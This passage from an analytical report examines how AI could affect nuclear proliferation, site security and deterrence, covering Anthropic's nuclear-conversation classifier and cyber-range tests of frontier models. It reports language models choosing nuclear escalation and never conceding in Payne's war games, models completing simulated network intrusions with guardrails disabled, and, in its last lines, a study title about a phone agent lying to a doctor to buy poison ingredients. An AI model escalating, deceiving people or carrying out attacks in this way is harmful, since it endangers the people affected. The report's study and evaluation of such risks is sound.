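With a constant rate of attempts, the percentages depend almost entirely on how many years concealment stays ahead of detection. Each such year adds about 0.045 expected undetected attempts (0.05 attempts per year, 90% of which escape detection). Under Disruptive AI in the ordinary case, concealment is ahead for 5.6 of the ten years, which gives 0.25 attempts, close to the 0.26 that Allison and Herzog report. The moonshot helps little under Transformative AI because it delays the point when concealment overtakes detection by only about four months. Under Limited AI it keeps detection ahead for the whole decade, though by the same equation concealment would catch up early in the eleventh year unless detection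 improved again.

Allison and Herzog conclude that when AI is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does. They also conclude that if AI improves as fast as in the Transformative scenario, better detection is no longer enough, and governments would do more good by controlling access to AI models or giving other countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

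Both lessons depend on how fast concealment improves. The seven-month doubling time is for the length of tasks AI models can do, but Allison and Herzog apply it to the concealment of a whole weapons programme. An enrichment plant does not become half as visible when AI can do tasks twice as long. The Limited scenario already looks out of date as a description of AI, since models have not levelled off at the ability of a graduate student, but it may still be a fair description of concealment.

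The ceiling matters even more. It is set at 120, about twice the highest score that detection reaches in the ordinary case, so concealment must eventually win. When Allison and Herzog raised the ceiling to 140, the risk in the fastest scenario rose by about 15%. If they had lowered it to 50, detection would have stayed ahead for all ten years, however fast AI improved. In practice, the outcome depends on whether AI and 3D printing could make a plant small enough to hide, and Allison and Herzog assume that technology can overcome most of the difficulty.

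They also give inspectors only one chance to catch each attempt, although South Africa's programme lasted about fifteen years. If inspectors had a separate 10% chance each year, they would catch a five-year programme 41% of the time. This affects the paper's recommendation to raise the minimum chance of detection, for example by sampling for radioactive traces over wider areas. Allison and Herzog write that raising it from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%. With a separate chance each year, the same change would reduce the risk from a five-year programme by about a quarter.

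### Where specialists expected AI to help

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked specialists to go through a weapons programme stage by stage. The year-long study, sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, combined interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered most of the core nuclear questions.

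Bajema and Zarka argue that AI can help directly with a step only if someone has turned it into data or machines can carry it out. Biology meets this condition better than nuclear weapons do, because companies and universities have already digitised so much of it. The basic science of nuclear weapons is public, but the details of their design are secret, and few commercial companies do similar work.

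In research and design, most respondents thought predictive AI, which learns from a specialised dataset to forecast or optimise something, could help with simulation and modelling if it had good data. They expected less from generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, especially for secret designs. In acquisition, Bajema and Zarka thought AI might help a government find suppliers or obtain material covertly.

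Respondents thought AI could help a government tune an enrichment process and find faults in it, but that a lack of data and the complexity of the work would limit this help. They expected robots and 3D printing to bring modest gains in making the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, and doubted that either would do much for the most sensitive parts, such as the plutonium core. Allison and Herzog are more worried about 3D printing, because they think it could produce parts for enrichment machines and so get round export controls. In weaponisation, better simulations could replace some physical tests, but people would still need practice to assemble and maintain the device. Better guidance and targeting would improve delivery, but this would be of little use to a government without a weapon.

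For all three kinds of weapon, Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It speeds up those who already have expertise and resources but does not bring everyone else up to their level. They judge that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear programme. Many of the specialists they interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to act on the answers.

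Bajema and Zarka also ask why a government would want AI for a nuclear weapons program when older methods have worked for decades. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will invent new kinds of nuclear weapon. It is a weaker reason to doubt that governments will use AI as a cheap substitute for engineers, because a government copying an old design still needs someone to do the calculations and find out why a machine has stopped.

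The survey has limits as evidence. When 20 people answer a question, each counts for five percentage points, and Bajema and Zarka report what most respondents thought without giving exact shares. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies. Bajema and Zarka also favoured specialists who advise or support governments, because they considered much of the published work speculative. These specialists know more than outsiders about what the secret data contain, but they may share blind spots with one another.

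### Does the verdict still hold?

The study looks five to ten years ahead, to about 2035. Bajema and Zarka add that the outlook could change quickly if AI were combined with capable robots, or if AI models matched or exceeded human knowledge in every field and began to advance science by themselves.

AI has moved some way towards the second condition. In 2025, Allison and Herzog cited models that had produced new proofs, and AI has since settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Converging Risks* (May 2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, concluded that leading systems could analyse scientific material and help plan multi-step scientific work, though unevenly. Performance is still uneven, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work. Still, specialists who formed their views on the chatbots of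 2024 or early 2025 probably underrated how much desk work AI would soon be able to do.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof. Checking a weapon design is much harder. A simulation is trustworthy only if someone has compared it with real test results, and governments keep most of those secret. A government could carry out its own test, but others would probably notice. Allison and Herzog mention that the organisation monitoring the nuclear test ban aims to detect at least 90% of one-kiloton explosions. A government might therefore get a good design from an AI and still not know whether to trust it, as Livermore's physicists could not be certain of their own design in 1967.

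Robots are further behind. AI models can control robots that do simple factory work, but these robots are far from being able to build or run an enrichment plant. Robots that could do so would also matter more, because plants cost far more than design. The "accelerator" verdict therefore probably still holds for nuclear weapons at the end of 2026, but it would be rash to assume that it will hold until 2035.

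### Theft and sabotage

Specialists worry mainly about what non-state groups could steal or damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held a series of workshops on this in 2025 with the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports that the nuclear experts repeatedly put two outcomes first, the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage of a nuclear site that released dangerous amounts of radiation. They ranked these above help with weapon design because the main bottleneck is access to material, not knowledge.

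Nuclear sites have several independent layers of defence, the chain described in the attack models, so that no single failure lets an intruder through. An AI that helped an attacker with only one layer would leave the others in place. The experts worried most that AI could weaken several layers at once by piecing together public information. The civilian nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its sites so that neighbours and regulators can judge their safety. Publishing it was less risky when people had to request the documents and read them themselves.

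In a companion report on the same discussions, Case Lackner and Kara say participants expected AI to help mainly with preparation, and to speed up familiar threats more than create new ones. Someone would probably still have to get inside the sites with the most dangerous material. Some participants also questioned how much of the danger was new, since older software can sift large collections of documents too.

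The Frontier Model Forum concludes that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models know. Nuclear knowledge is hard to use without material, whereas some knowledge in biology and chemistry is dangerous in itself. The Forum's conclusion is convenient for AI companies because it leaves much of the work to others, and the Forum also funded the workshops behind Case Lackner and Kara's report. But the conclusion fits the history of nuclear programmes, and Bajema and Zarka reached a similar view of material with funding from a different sponsor.

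The conclusion does not apply to governments. A country with its own enrichment plant does not need to steal anything, so the workshops cannot settle whether Allison and Herzog are right to worry about hidden state programmes. The Forum also calls its findings preliminary, partly because secrecy keeps AI developers from seeing realistic accounts of how an attack might unfold. This makes it hard for them to design a good test or decide what result should alarm them.

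### What AI developers do about nuclear risk

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had outside experts test it in fields including nuclear warhead verification. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023), neither OpenAI nor the testers the magazine contacted disclosed details of the tests.

Anthropic approached the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year testing in a secure setting whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous information. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch on 21 August 2025.

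According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let it share them. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on invented conversations, and the NNSA checked the results. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the conversations correctly, catching 94.8% of those about weapons and flagging none of the harmless ones.

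Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations concerned weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* gives the total as just over 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80. Even a small error rate matters because almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics has a good reason. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, there would be about ten false alarms for every real case.

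The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic applies it to only a percentage of Claude's traffic, but partial coverage can still be useful because a weapons project would take many conversations and a single flagged one could reveal it.

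Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers Anthropic's project to keep its AI from helping build nuclear weapons "security theater". Her reason, according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, is that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

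Khlaaf is right that the classifier's success is weak evidence about the danger. The accuracy figures measure how well it recognises the subject of a conversation, not whether Claude's answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. The NNSA may have tested that, but Anthropic's account of the classifier does not give the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier guards against a real danger.

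Her argument about training data is less convincing. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no secret data either, yet their design was apparently workable. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson discuss how the US Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI. Under the Act, information about weapon design can be secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person used only public sources. An AI that combined public papers in the right way could therefore produce a secret that nobody had given it. The best reason for involving the NNSA is that the AI's developer would struggle to notice this, because only people who already know the secret can recognise a correct answer.

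Companies also have written policies on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger guardrails, but they have treated nuclear risk inconsistently. OpenAI's first framework tracked it together with chemical, biological and radiological threats. In April 2025 the company revised the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for research. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these risks could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking, and it was still developing ways to test for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, again includes nuclear risk among the categories it assesses. This is probably because the rules group nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones.

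An earlier version of Anthropic's policy grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and set ability thresholds at which a model would need stronger protection. A model could reach a threshold because it is good at biology, which would not show how much it could help with a nuclear weapon. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and provides for risk reports with outside review. Reviewers could check a company's reasoning about nuclear risk only if they were allowed to see the secret evidence.

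These measures don't apply to other developers' open-weight models. Governments can run the best of those models most easily, so the measures do more to stop individuals than states.

### Established powers, capable states and newcomers

Bajema and Zarka seem to give two answers about who would gain most from AI. In the main text, they say states with strong technical expertise and resources would. In the nuclear appendix, they expect AI to affect countries newly seeking nuclear weapons more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. The two answers are consistent if the country that gains most has good engineers and advanced industry but no nuclear weapons.

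Established nuclear powers have the secret data that others lack, and they intend to use AI. American weapons laboratories plan to have it schedule and steer experiments, according to Scientific American. But these countries already have nuclear weapons, so their use of AI does not increase the number of nuclear-armed states.

Allison and Herzog's calculation is also mainly about capable countries without the bomb. Their ten potential proliferators already know how to produce fissile material, and the extra attempts in their most alarming scenarios come from two or three more such states. Some of these countries have legal, inspected enrichment plants, so they have already paid for the most expensive part of a weapons programme and would gain more from help with design.

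AI might help such a country work faster and more secretly, but it would not determine whether the country could build a bomb, since the government could probably hire the physicists it needed. A small team with AI agents could prepare a design years in advance, with fewer people who might leak it, while the plant kept making fuel under IAEA safeguards. If the government later diverted material, inspectors might still notice, but other countries would have less time to respond before a weapon was ready. This danger is more plausible than the secret plants in the Transformative scenario because AI would not have to hide a plant. The time saved would be small, however, if producing enough material or building the device took longer than designing it.

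Scholars disagree about whether AI can make up for weak institutions in newcomer states with little industry. Allison and Herzog discuss an objection from another scholar, Montgomery, that states may struggle to use new technology in nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier equipment. They reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most countries have people who know how to use it. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone force.

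The comparison does not help them much. The hobbyists had spent years flying drones, which was the skill the army needed, but people who use chatbots have practiced asking questions, not running centrifuges. A country in Libya's position would still lack skilled staff and a working ministry to direct them.

Researchers could narrow this disagreement without using secret information by asking engineers to set up and run an unfamiliar but harmless industrial process, giving only some of them AI, and measuring how much it closed the gap between novices and experienced staff. If AI helped novices most, newcomers such as Libya would be a greater worry than the survey suggests. If it mainly helped people who already knew the work, the specialists' conclusion would have more support than the 20 to 42 opinions it rests on now.

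## What AI could add to an existing nuclear arsenal

The nine states that have nuclear weapons already have the fissile material that is the main obstacle for everyone else. They could fight a nuclear war without making more, so other things must have held them back. One is that no attacker could count on destroying a major rival's weapons before the rival fired back. Another is that a person has to decide to launch, and people hesitate. AI could weaken both restraints, though the evidence is thin because governments keep most of what they do with their nuclear forces secret.

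### Finding hidden weapons

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. Governments protect their missiles by putting them on submarines, driving them around on trucks and burying them in hardened silos. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) writes that to escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, keep the enemy from launching as soon as it saw the attack coming, and shoot down whatever survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

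Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept countries from constantly tracking a rival's submarines and missile trucks. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine, and the same satellites could look for missile trucks. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once it was found. But watching every ocean all the time would take a huge number of satellites and drones. Missile defence has a similar problem. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. If AI did most of the design and testing, and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects that AI will make military hardware cost about a tenth as much by the mid-2030s.

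The spending figures in the article suggest that costs would fall less than tenfold. At two American rocket companies, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. The other 31% to 51% went mainly to building and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. An interceptor that now costs $10 million would still cost more than $3 million, so shooting down a $1 million missile would still cost more than the missile. Pimpale replies that production also includes office work, and that much of the price of a satellite component covers design and testing. Automating that work could cut costs further, but a tenfold reduction would require eliminating most production costs.

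Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That requires a large lead in AI lasting the years it takes to build satellites and interceptors. In September 2026 President Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Raschka's comparison of models suggests that the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. Even a year looks too short to build such a system.

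An AI-assisted search for nuclear weapons would also have to be almost perfect to prevent retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.6%. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99%, it destroys them all 37% of the time, and even at 99.9% it fails about one time in ten. Missile defence would lower the success rate the attacker needs. If each launcher carried one missile and interceptors stopped four out of five, an attacker with a 95% success rate would face an average of one missile getting through instead of five. But one missile can destroy a city, and a single submarine missed by the search could carry many missiles.

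Unlike a fraud, a disarming strike must succeed almost completely, and nobody can test it on the real enemy beforehand. A leader would have to risk the country on an estimate, such as 99.9%, that came from exercises and simulations.

In *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, a Bulgarian version of their analysis, Carnegie Endowment researchers Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even very good AI might fail to spot a missile under a bridge or separate a submarine's sound from ocean noise. The attacker would then have to hit hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air at the same moment. They also expect rivals to adapt, as they have throughout the nuclear age.

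Some adaptations are cheap. A decoy launcher only has to look real to a sensor, and a country with 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys forces the attacker either to hit all 1,000 targets or to work out which are real. AI would help the attacker tell them apart, but the defender could also use AI to test its decoys against the kind of software the attacker is likely to have. Pimpale is right that a country cannot win by building more silos if each one costs more than the weapons that destroy it, but this objection is much weaker against using decoys or moving the launchers more often.

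### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 Chris Buckley reported in the *New York Times* on more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), some of the military researchers doubt that China's arsenal of about 620 warheads would survive an American strike guided by AI. A Taiwanese account, 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, reports that Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the *Times* that China worries the United States could hit any weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place.

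The most quoted figure in the report comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The figure is hypothetical. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* explains that the change would be in the information that reaches decision-makers before the order to fire. A country planning a surprise attack can choose when to strike silos, which do not move, so a faster decision would help it little there. It would help more against a missile truck that is about to drive back into a tunnel.

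The studies are much better evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about than of what American forces can do. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that Buckley's report does not show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially the mobile and hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers in any country may also describe a foreign threat in strong terms to get funding to counter it.

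The fear can do damage even if it is mistaken. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and in July tested a long-range missile from a submarine. Buckley's report suggests that worry about American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons and to rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists raised a similar danger, that a country that expects to lose its weapons may feel pressure to use them first. This is the most convincing part of the case that AI threatens deterrence, because it requires only that leaders cannot rule out that their rival has cheap interceptors or a perfect way to find hidden weapons.

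### Payne's simulated crises

If AI also shortens the time for a decision, leaders may rely on it for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would behave as leaders in a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

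In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. Both sides then chose an action at the same time, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne also included accidents, in which an action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

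Press accounts differ on what happened in 95% of the games, and the paper uses that figure for two different results. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side also reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target, in every game except the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. But Payne counts every choice at or above the tactical level, and two of the higher options are threats of a strategic strike, not attacks. The second figure may therefore somewhat overstate how often a model used a weapon.

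| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the tactical level or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic threats or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told to expect an imminent enemy strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After nuclear escalation to the tactical level or above, the opponent de-escalated only 14% or 18% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two counts one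 uses.

GPT-5.2 changed the most. In games without a deadline it mostly held back and lost, but in every game with a deadline it reached the tactical level. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. The deadline may not be the cause, because those scenarios also had higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

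The results are weak evidence about what governments would do, mainly because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Conceding usually meant losing ground, while millions of deaths did not lower a player's score. The instructions also encouraged escalation, in one scenario by warning that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. Escalating was therefore a reasonable strategy for winning the game. Real leaders have other concerns, including their families, voters or rivals at home, and officers who might refuse an order.

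No people played Payne's game, so the results cannot show whether they would have been more careful than the models. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which older models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in Payne's study played only 21 games, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance, and all three models are now out of date.

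Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The experiment is more relevant to the advice that models might give officials. A model's recommendation may depend heavily on how an official describes the situation, and an official who believes that time is running out will probably tell the model so.

### Petrov and Perimeter

People and machines shared these decisions during the Cold War. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, had no confirmation from ground radar, and did not fully trust the new satellites. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the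 glare of rocket engines.

Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. His refusal shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake. But it is weak evidence of how often people would, because if an officer had believed such an alarm and a war had followed, nobody might have survived to record the case.

An AI that compared the satellite data with the radar might have dismissed the 1983 alarm faster than Petrov did. It would have had more trouble with the false alarm of November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken this for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains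 the same data that the sensors would report during an attack. Recognizing the mistake required information from outside the sensor data.

Developers would also struggle to test such an AI. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so every warning of one has been false. The AI could learn from real examples of false alarms, but it would have to rely on simulations to learn what an attack looks like.

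The Soviet Union went further towards automating retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response, so in the mid-1980s they brought into service a system called Perimeter, which the journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Once the leadership had activated it in a crisis, the system checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the order to fire to the remaining missiles. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union kept the officers.

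Perimeter therefore still depended on people who could refuse to launch, but only a handful of them, alone underground and with every reason to think their country had been destroyed. Its defenders argue that it made war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case can wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing at once. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may also be more credible to an enemy because people have less control over them. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders without deterring American ones. Less human control would also make a mistake harder to stop.

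### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France have all said that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. China first said so in November 2024, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

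Progress since then has been modest. The *New York Times* found that the two governments had held no formal talks on the subject after Lima. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. On 19 November they met President Putin in Shenzhen, where the three leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Clubic, but 聯合新聞網 reports that they did not discuss using AI in nuclear weapons.

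The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua was vaguer, reporting Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it fairly easy to disown the idea of an algorithm that launches weapons but have not yet formally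 committed to renouncing it.

Even a formal promise about the launch order would cover only the last step. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data and gives the president a confident recommendation. The president still decides, but has no other information to go on, and people tend to defer to computers. Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly told the *New York Times* that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch, even though nobody is handing it the decision itself. Petrov could disagree with the computer because he also had a separate radar report and some knowledge of strategy.

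American forces do not seem to be rushing to use AI in nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026), say that the Pentagon gives this lower priority than using AI in planning, intelligence and office work. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts have also looked for ways to use AI in China's command systems and have discussed the risks.

### AI as a help to warning and safety

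Some uses of AI could make nuclear weapons safer. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting objected to treating AI as simply good or bad for nuclear risk. They saw less danger in using it for research than for advice on whether to launch. The organisation's list of safer uses includes maintenance, help with verifying agreements, and finding security flaws before an enemy does. Predicting when a part will fail is a good example because engineers have time to check the prediction.

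Early warning is the hardest case to judge. AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, which would give a leader more time to decide during the half-hour or so that a missile takes to fly between continents. That benefit disappears if the armed forces use the saved time to act sooner. One participant at the meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. The risk also depends heavily on which weapons a country has. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on a warning, so a false warning would be less dangerous.

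An agreement to limit AI in nuclear forces would be difficult to verify. Satellites can photograph a new silo or submarine, but they cannot show what software a computer is running, and the same article argues that even inspectors on site could easily be misled. Perry World House is more hopeful, arguing that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would not go out of date at once, and that companies have already published many of the standards for testing AI. Neither point explains how to detect a government that hides what it runs. Common testing standards could still be useful, since each government has its own reasons to avoid a false alarm.

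Governments can also review their own arsenals without a treaty or trust in a rival. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold independent reviews of how its weapons could go off by accident or without authorization, and to cover AI in those reviews. For each warning system that uses AI, a review could check whether the officer on duty has a separate source to compare it with and enough time to do so.

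## Controlled tests of AI on attack tasks

Researchers can rehearse a hack or a fraud and count how often it works, which is impossible for a disarming nuclear strike on a real enemy. In 2025 and 2026 they had AI agents break into simulated company networks and misuse ordinary phone apps. They also got chatbots to plan physical attacks, and watched novices do laboratory work with and without AI advice. The AI did nearly all the work in some of these tests and very little in others.

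### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks without harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses ranges to see how far a model can get by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and a later version did so in six of ten. The later version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

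If all 32 steps have to work in turn, a version that succeeds in three attempts out of ten gets each step right about 96% of the time, and one that succeeds in six out of ten does so about 98% of the time. The later version may therefore have been only slightly more reliable at each step, even though it completed all the steps twice as often.

The builders of AISI's earlier ranges deliberately left a way through, so there was always a route for a persistent model to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no planted route. A security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

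Two OpenAI models beat the simulation before the end of the year. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut one other run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models' goal was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems, and they had to work out for themselves how to do it.

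GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might still fail sometimes. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because two independent attempts at 78% give a 95% chance of at least one success.

AISI turned off the models' guardrails against hacking, so the runs show what the models can do for someone who has bypassed those guardrails. The runs may also show what open-weight models will soon be able to do. If open-weight models continue to lag by the six to seven months that Barry found on cyber tasks, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027.

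The range also had no active defenders. Its machines ran protective software, but no person or AI responded to alarms, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Some protections that a real company might use were turned off because they worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

A setup error made the task easier still by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got partway in. The runs therefore show how well the models can go from a foothold to control of important systems, but provide little evidence of how well they can gain that foothold. Attackers often get in by deceiving an employee, but the simulated company had no employees.

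### What $168 buys

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $150 an hour, $168 would buy a little over an hour of a security specialist's time.

AISI compared the models only with each other, so the cost of a human team on the same range is a guess. Three specialists working for two weeks at $100 an hour each would cost $24,000, about 140 times as much as the model. The institute estimated that even The Last Ones, a much easier range, would take a skilled person about 20 hours, or $2,000 at the same rate. The multiple depends on these assumptions, but the model is far cheaper than any plausible estimate for the team.

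An attacker, however, would have to pay more than $168, because finding a victim, getting around the guardrails, gaining the first foothold and turning the access into money would all cost extra.

Governments already have hackers, so the low price matters more to a small gang that could never have hired three specialists but could afford dozens of attempts. This is an inference from the price, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

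### Ordinary phone apps

Many harmful operations require no hacking. Fraudsters and harassers mostly use ordinary apps, and so can a phone-use agent, which looks at the screen and decides where to tap and what to type. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents would carry out harmful requests in 27 commercial apps.

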